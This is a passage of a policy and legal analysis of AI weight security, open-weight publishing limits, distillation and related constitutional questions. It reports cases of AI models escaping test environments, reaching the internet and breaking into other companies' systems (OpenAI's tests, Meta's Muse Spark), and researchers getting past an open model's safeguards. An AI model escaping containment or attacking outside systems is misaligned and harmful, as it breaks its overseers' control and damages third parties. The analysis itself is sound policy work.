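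A single company has little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits the country as a whole. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national effort to reach that level. Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 experts, want the government to share classified warnings with AI companies, help vet their staff, and decide how it will respond if a foreign state steals weights. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and could profit from their advice, as the paper discloses. But they point to a lack of agreed security standards, which RAND and the SL5 Task Force also found.

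### What developers do now

Thiergart said in her talk that companies' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic's claims are broadly consistent with that. Its ASL-3 security standard, part of a company scale separate from RAND's, aims to protect weights from non-state attackers, except about ten groups with state-like resources. It doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection from about SL2 to about SL4 depending on what a model could do, with SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. These recommendations don't show what protection the company has in place.

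OpenAI's head of information security and several Anthropic employees contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement suggests that the companies take state attackers seriously, but it doesn't commit either company to the standard.

### The record of theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Two earlier leaks come close to theft. RAND counts Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a Mistral model in 2024, as cases in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks seem to have come from outsiders the developer had given the files to, so better security on the developer's own servers would probably not have prevented them.

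Incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses at leading companies, though none described here is known to have involved stolen weights. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. The incident shows that a company's protection depends on its contractors.

On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A recorder can't copy weights, but it might capture conversations about how a company trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this knowledge, and limits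 on outgoing data would not prevent such leaks.

Also in October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. The weights may have been safe because Anthropic keeps them apart from its office software, but the incident didn't test how well the weights are protected.

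The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that does discover a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and California's law requires it to report the theft only if someone is hurt.

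Suppose each theft by a state has a 10 percent chance of becoming public within two years. If three had happened, the chance that none became public in that time would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. The public record would therefore look much the same whether or not states had stolen weights. It is better evidence about criminals, who would probably try to sell or post what they stole, revealing the theft.

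### What a lawmaker could require

A law that named a security level would tell Larkfield more clearly what to do than one that asked for "reasonable" protection. But RAND did not write its levels as a compliance standard, and a statute would have to specify whether it required the goal or the list of measures. Compliance with the list would be easier to prove, because Larkfield can show that only 20 people are able to copy A but not that it would stop every criminal syndicate. However, a fixed list goes out of date, particularly if AI makes ordinary criminals better at hacking, as Nevo expects. Congress could have an agency update the list.

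The choice of level matters even more. SL3 is demanding but feasible, and leading companies may already be close to it. A rule requiring SL4 would need a transition period while confidential computing improves. If Congress required SL5 for hosted models today, Larkfield would have to shut A down, and the rule would face the First Amendment problems of a security standard that most developers can't afford to meet.

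A reasonableness standard adjusts more easily. Once confidential computing works well on AI chips, a court could find it unreasonable not to use it, without any change to the statute. Until then, courts would probably look at what other companies do, which would make today's level of security, roughly SL3, the norm and leave nation-states able to steal weights. Enforcing the standard only after a theft would also do little, because the most serious thefts are the least likely to be discovered, so regulators would need to inspect companies beforehand. Gekker and colleagues argue against telling companies to "adequately protect" weights and prefer controls that an inspector can measure. Such controls would also help an agency avoid the vagueness that led a court to throw out the order against LabMD.

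A disclosure requirement would burden companies least and suits the current uncertainty about how secure they are, but a regulator would learn very little from a general description of "appropriate access controls". A law could instead require Larkfield to report, in confidence, how many copies of A exist, how many people can make another, how long a thief would need to remove a four-bit copy at the maximum permitted rate, and when outsiders last tried to steal it. Regulators could then compare answers across companies to decide which measures to require.

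## What security rules can and cannot do in place of limits on publishing

A security duty makes it harder to steal the weights of Larkfield's model A, but does almost nothing about the other ways people could get A's dangerous abilities. Even if Larkfield prevented all theft, another developer might publish an equally capable model. A competitor might train one independently, or use distillation to copy some of A's abilities from its answers. A criminal might use A through Larkfield's own service if the safeguards failed.

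### How a capability spreads

| Route | Who gains the capability | Weight-security duty | Limit on American publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | Makes it harder | No effect |
| Release by an American developer | Everyone | No effect | Prevents or delays it |
| Release by a foreign developer | Everyone | No effect | No effect |
| Distillation | The developer that copies | Little effect | Stops only American copiers from publishing the result |
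| Independent development | The other developer | No effect | Stops only American developers from publishing the result |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Users who get past its safeguards | No effect | No effect |

A closed model can also do harm without its capabilities spreading. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, when the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, although nobody had stolen or published any weights. OpenAI took about ten days to notice.

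### How long secrecy lasts

A capability stays confined only until the earliest route opens. If t is the number of months until each route would give it to the people Congress is worried about, confinement lasts

T = min(t_theft, t_release, t_distillation, t_independent, t_misuse).

Suppose Larkfield opens A to customers on January 1, its safeguards hold, and an equally capable open model appears six months later. If a thief would have copied A after two months and sold it to criminals, perfect security keeps A's capabilities from them for six months instead of two. Defences that could hold for ten years would add no more time. If the thief would have needed eight months, security adds no time, because the open model appears first.

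Larkfield can't know in advance whether anyone will succeed in stealing A. If there is a one-in-four chance of theft, and a successful theft would happen halfway through the six months on average, perfect security adds an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 months, or about three weeks. Security usually gains nothing, but when a theft would otherwise have succeeded, it keeps a hostile state from getting A an average of three months early.

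The calculation also leaves out the time developers usually have a model before they offer it to anyone. If Larkfield used A internally for two months before launch, security would protect it for eight months in all. Outsiders can't send prompts to A during those two months, so they can't misuse it through the service or distil it. Theft is then almost the only way to get A itself, so a security duty does the most good during this period.

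Researchers can measure how soon open models catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index of ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

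The gap varies. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the gap grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time from a capability's first appearance to its open release may be longer.

Other measurements give different results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber tests, while the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with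 published questions from those with secret ones.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (December 2026) | General ability | About 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |
| Epoch AI (May 2026) | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla (September 2026) | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI (summer 2026) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry (October 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
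| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in 2026.

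These figures weaken the case for a limit that applies only to American publishers. If a Chinese developer matches a closed model after three months and an American one does so after six, confinement lasts three months whether or not the American release is forbidden.

Such a limit would matter if an American developer were about to publish a capability before Chinese developers did. If B matched the best closed models and Larkfield posted it today, everyone would have that capability about three months before a Chinese developer was likely to supply it. The limit would also matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, since American developers would then be the first to release each new capability. Otherwise, it would mainly lead Americans who want an open model to use Chinese ones.

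A security duty is also limited because the criminals it can keep out can wait a few months for an open model, and China, one of the states that are much harder to keep out, has its own developers close behind.

### Why a benchmark gap is a rough guide to danger

A six-month gap between open models and the leaders doesn't mean the public is safe for six months. Benchmark scores depend partly on which questions the tester asks. Developers can train their models for tests with published questions, which may be why open models look closer to the leaders on public benchmarks than on private ones.

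Even a good test may measure only part of an attack. On 70 separate hacking tasks set by AISI, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model almost seven months older. AISI gave this result less weight because it came from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also lacked the staff and software that would defend real ones.

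A less capable model can also be more dangerous if it refuses less or costs less to run. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against about $85 with closed models from Anthropic. The open model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one attempt with a closed model.

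Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how a period of confinement can work. In April 2026, the company announced that the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, less than five months after the announcement, Zhipu AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities.

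Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

The results so far have been less catastrophic than some people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his earlier judgement that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start, with more attacks but no collapse. A few weeks after he made that judgement, a wave of critical vulnerabilities came to light that some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely defends his view but admits he is nervous about it.

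He points out that finding a vulnerability is only one step in an attack. In one experiment, an open model found a way to steal files from people who visited a website, but a criminal would still have to set up the site and get victims to visit it. This suggests that capability scores overstate the immediate danger. The argument is weaker for future models, which may carry out more of the steps themselves.

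### Distillation

Larkfield can look for accounts that send the very large number of prompts distillation requires, but it sells A's answers, so it can't withhold them without closing its service.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The technique is common, and Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter defending open weights, asks policymakers to distinguish it from unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models.

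The disagreement is therefore partly about permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the best legal theory in most cases, ahead of copyright or trade-secret claims. But a contract doesn't bind anyone who never agreed to it, such as a company that buys the answers from someone else.

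It is also unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them had published a measurement that would settle the question.

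Suppose that without distillation, Chinese open models would be nine months behind, while American open models would still be six months behind. Stopping distillation would then extend confinement from three months to six, when the American models would arrive. A limit on American publishers, which adds nothing while distillation continues, would add another three months. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by only two weeks, stopping it would add two weeks, and the limit would still add nothing.

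A law against distillation could raise free speech questions, depending on how Congress wrote it. A ban on opening accounts under false names would target fraud, but a ban on training on any model's answers would also affect researchers who study how models behave, and they could argue that they were learning from lawfully obtained text.

### The argument over open models

In its 2024 report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict publishing weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence on whether open weights added risk beyond that from closed models and other technology, and acting if the evidence justified it. AISI does much of this monitoring in Britain, as does the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking abilities of any open model at its release, but was well below the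 strongest closed American models.

By July 2026, after Kimi K3, some officials wanted to do more than monitor. Axios reported that the letter's signatories also included Google and OpenAI. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

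Amodei agreed that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments would take years to develop and distribute.

Each side's argument fits some dangers better than others. A programmer can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw in software, and can sometimes fix it the same day. The attack on Hugging Face supports the signatories on this point, since Mishcon de Reya notes that Hugging Face's staff were defending themselves with commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. Biological dangers are different, because nobody can update the human immune system as quickly as software. Both sides also have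 money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

They were closer on a ban than the public argument suggested. Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models because the ban probably wouldn't reach terrorists and criminals. It also wouldn't affect what he fears most, an authoritarian government with better models than America's, since such a government could train them in secret. He wanted mandatory safety tests, restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, and an end to industrial-scale distillation.

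The White House took a different approach in August with a new testing framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Developers voluntarily submit models for a 30-day government review before release. During the review, each model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who has access. The framework expressly places no restrictions on open models after their release.

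*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models to the White House framework for testing AI models. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check what it required.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that leaving open-weight models out of the review makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which could have the same fault. Under the framework, the decision to publish would put the new model outside the government's review.

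Testers can measure what an open model does after they have removed its safeguards, which is what the government most needs to know about it. People often object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, sometimes in minutes, but that objection applies only to tests of the safeguards themselves. MacCarthy replies to it that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. That reply is weak because a closed model's host can block or monitor attempts to retrain it.

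MacCarthy also thinks that reviews must be backed by a ban on models that fail them. He accepts that some people would still find copies, but argues that most people depend on sites such as Hugging Face or on rented computers, which American law can reach. A ban would probably stop casual misusers and legitimate companies but do little against a foreign state. It would also limit what both websites and developers can publish, which raises all the constitutional problems of a limit on publishing.

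### Measures short of a ban

Congress could require Larkfield to test B, or let the government test it, and still leave the company free to publish B whatever the results. Software companies and hospitals would learn from the results what to prepare for. As with thefts, a duty to report the results in confidence would be easier to defend than a duty to publish them. Any required wait before release would need to be short. Chinese developers might ignore a testing requirement, but CAISI can test their models once the weights are public. Amodei thinks testing before release has to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because it faces that risk too.

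The government can also attach conditions to its spending. It could buy only models that have passed certain tests, or give public computing time only to laboratories that secure their weights. The First Amendment allows it to decide what it is paying for but limits its power to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

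The Pentagon could therefore pay Larkfield for a special version of A and require the company to keep that version's weights secret. But if the Pentagon refused to buy A because Larkfield had published B, it would be using the contract to control publishing that the contract doesn't cover. Larkfield would then have a much stronger First Amendment claim, provided that publishing B counts as speech.

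Larkfield might also release B in stages without any law requiring it. It could host B for ninety days, watch how people misuse it, give security researchers early access, and post the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Project Glasswing was a staged release of a closed model, and the same approach could give defenders time to prepare before an open release. But the developer may lose users to a competitor that doesn't wait.

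A staged release raises no First Amendment question if the developer chooses it freely. MacCarthy calls the August framework "voluntary in name only", because companies that don't cooperate may fear export controls, and the June order against Anthropic made that fear realistic. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If an official told Larkfield to delay B or face an export order on A, Larkfield could rely on *Vullo*, but it would have to prove that the official made a threat, not just a request.

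Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration has considered several measures for Chinese models. One would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. A third would have security agencies publish advice against using the models.

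Moonshot probably couldn't challenge these measures under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it. Americans who want the models might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If a court accepts that weights are speech, an American researcher could argue that requiring a licence to download Kimi is a similar obstacle. Official advice raises no such problem, since the government may give its own opinion as long as it doesn't threaten anyone who disagrees.

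Stronger defences make the length of confinement less important. If defenders need D months to prepare for a capability, and it stays confined for T months, the public is exposed for

E = max(0, D − T) months.

If software companies need six months to fix the flaws a new model can find, and the model stays confined for only four and a half months, people are exposed for about six weeks. Confining the model for another six weeks would remove the exposure, but so would fixing the flaws six weeks sooner.

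Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update that contains them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to identify the flaws they repaired and build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Shipping updates sooner would shorten the period in which such attacks work. Mozilla could also choose to keep a fix private until the update is ready, but a law that forced it to do so would restrict the publication of source code, which *Junger* protects.

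Mishcon de Reya compares the general approach to cryptography, in which designers assume that an attacker knows how the system works. In its view, closed weights may provide extra time but won't change the long-term outcome. This is persuasive for software, where defenders can use the time to make repairs, but less reassuring for biology. If vaccines and other protections take three years and a dangerous capability stays confined for six months, the public is exposed for two and a half years, and three more months of secrecy would shorten that by only a tenth. Checks at other points may then do more good, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen orders and customers. Such a rule regulates the sale of a physical product and leaves everyone free to publish.
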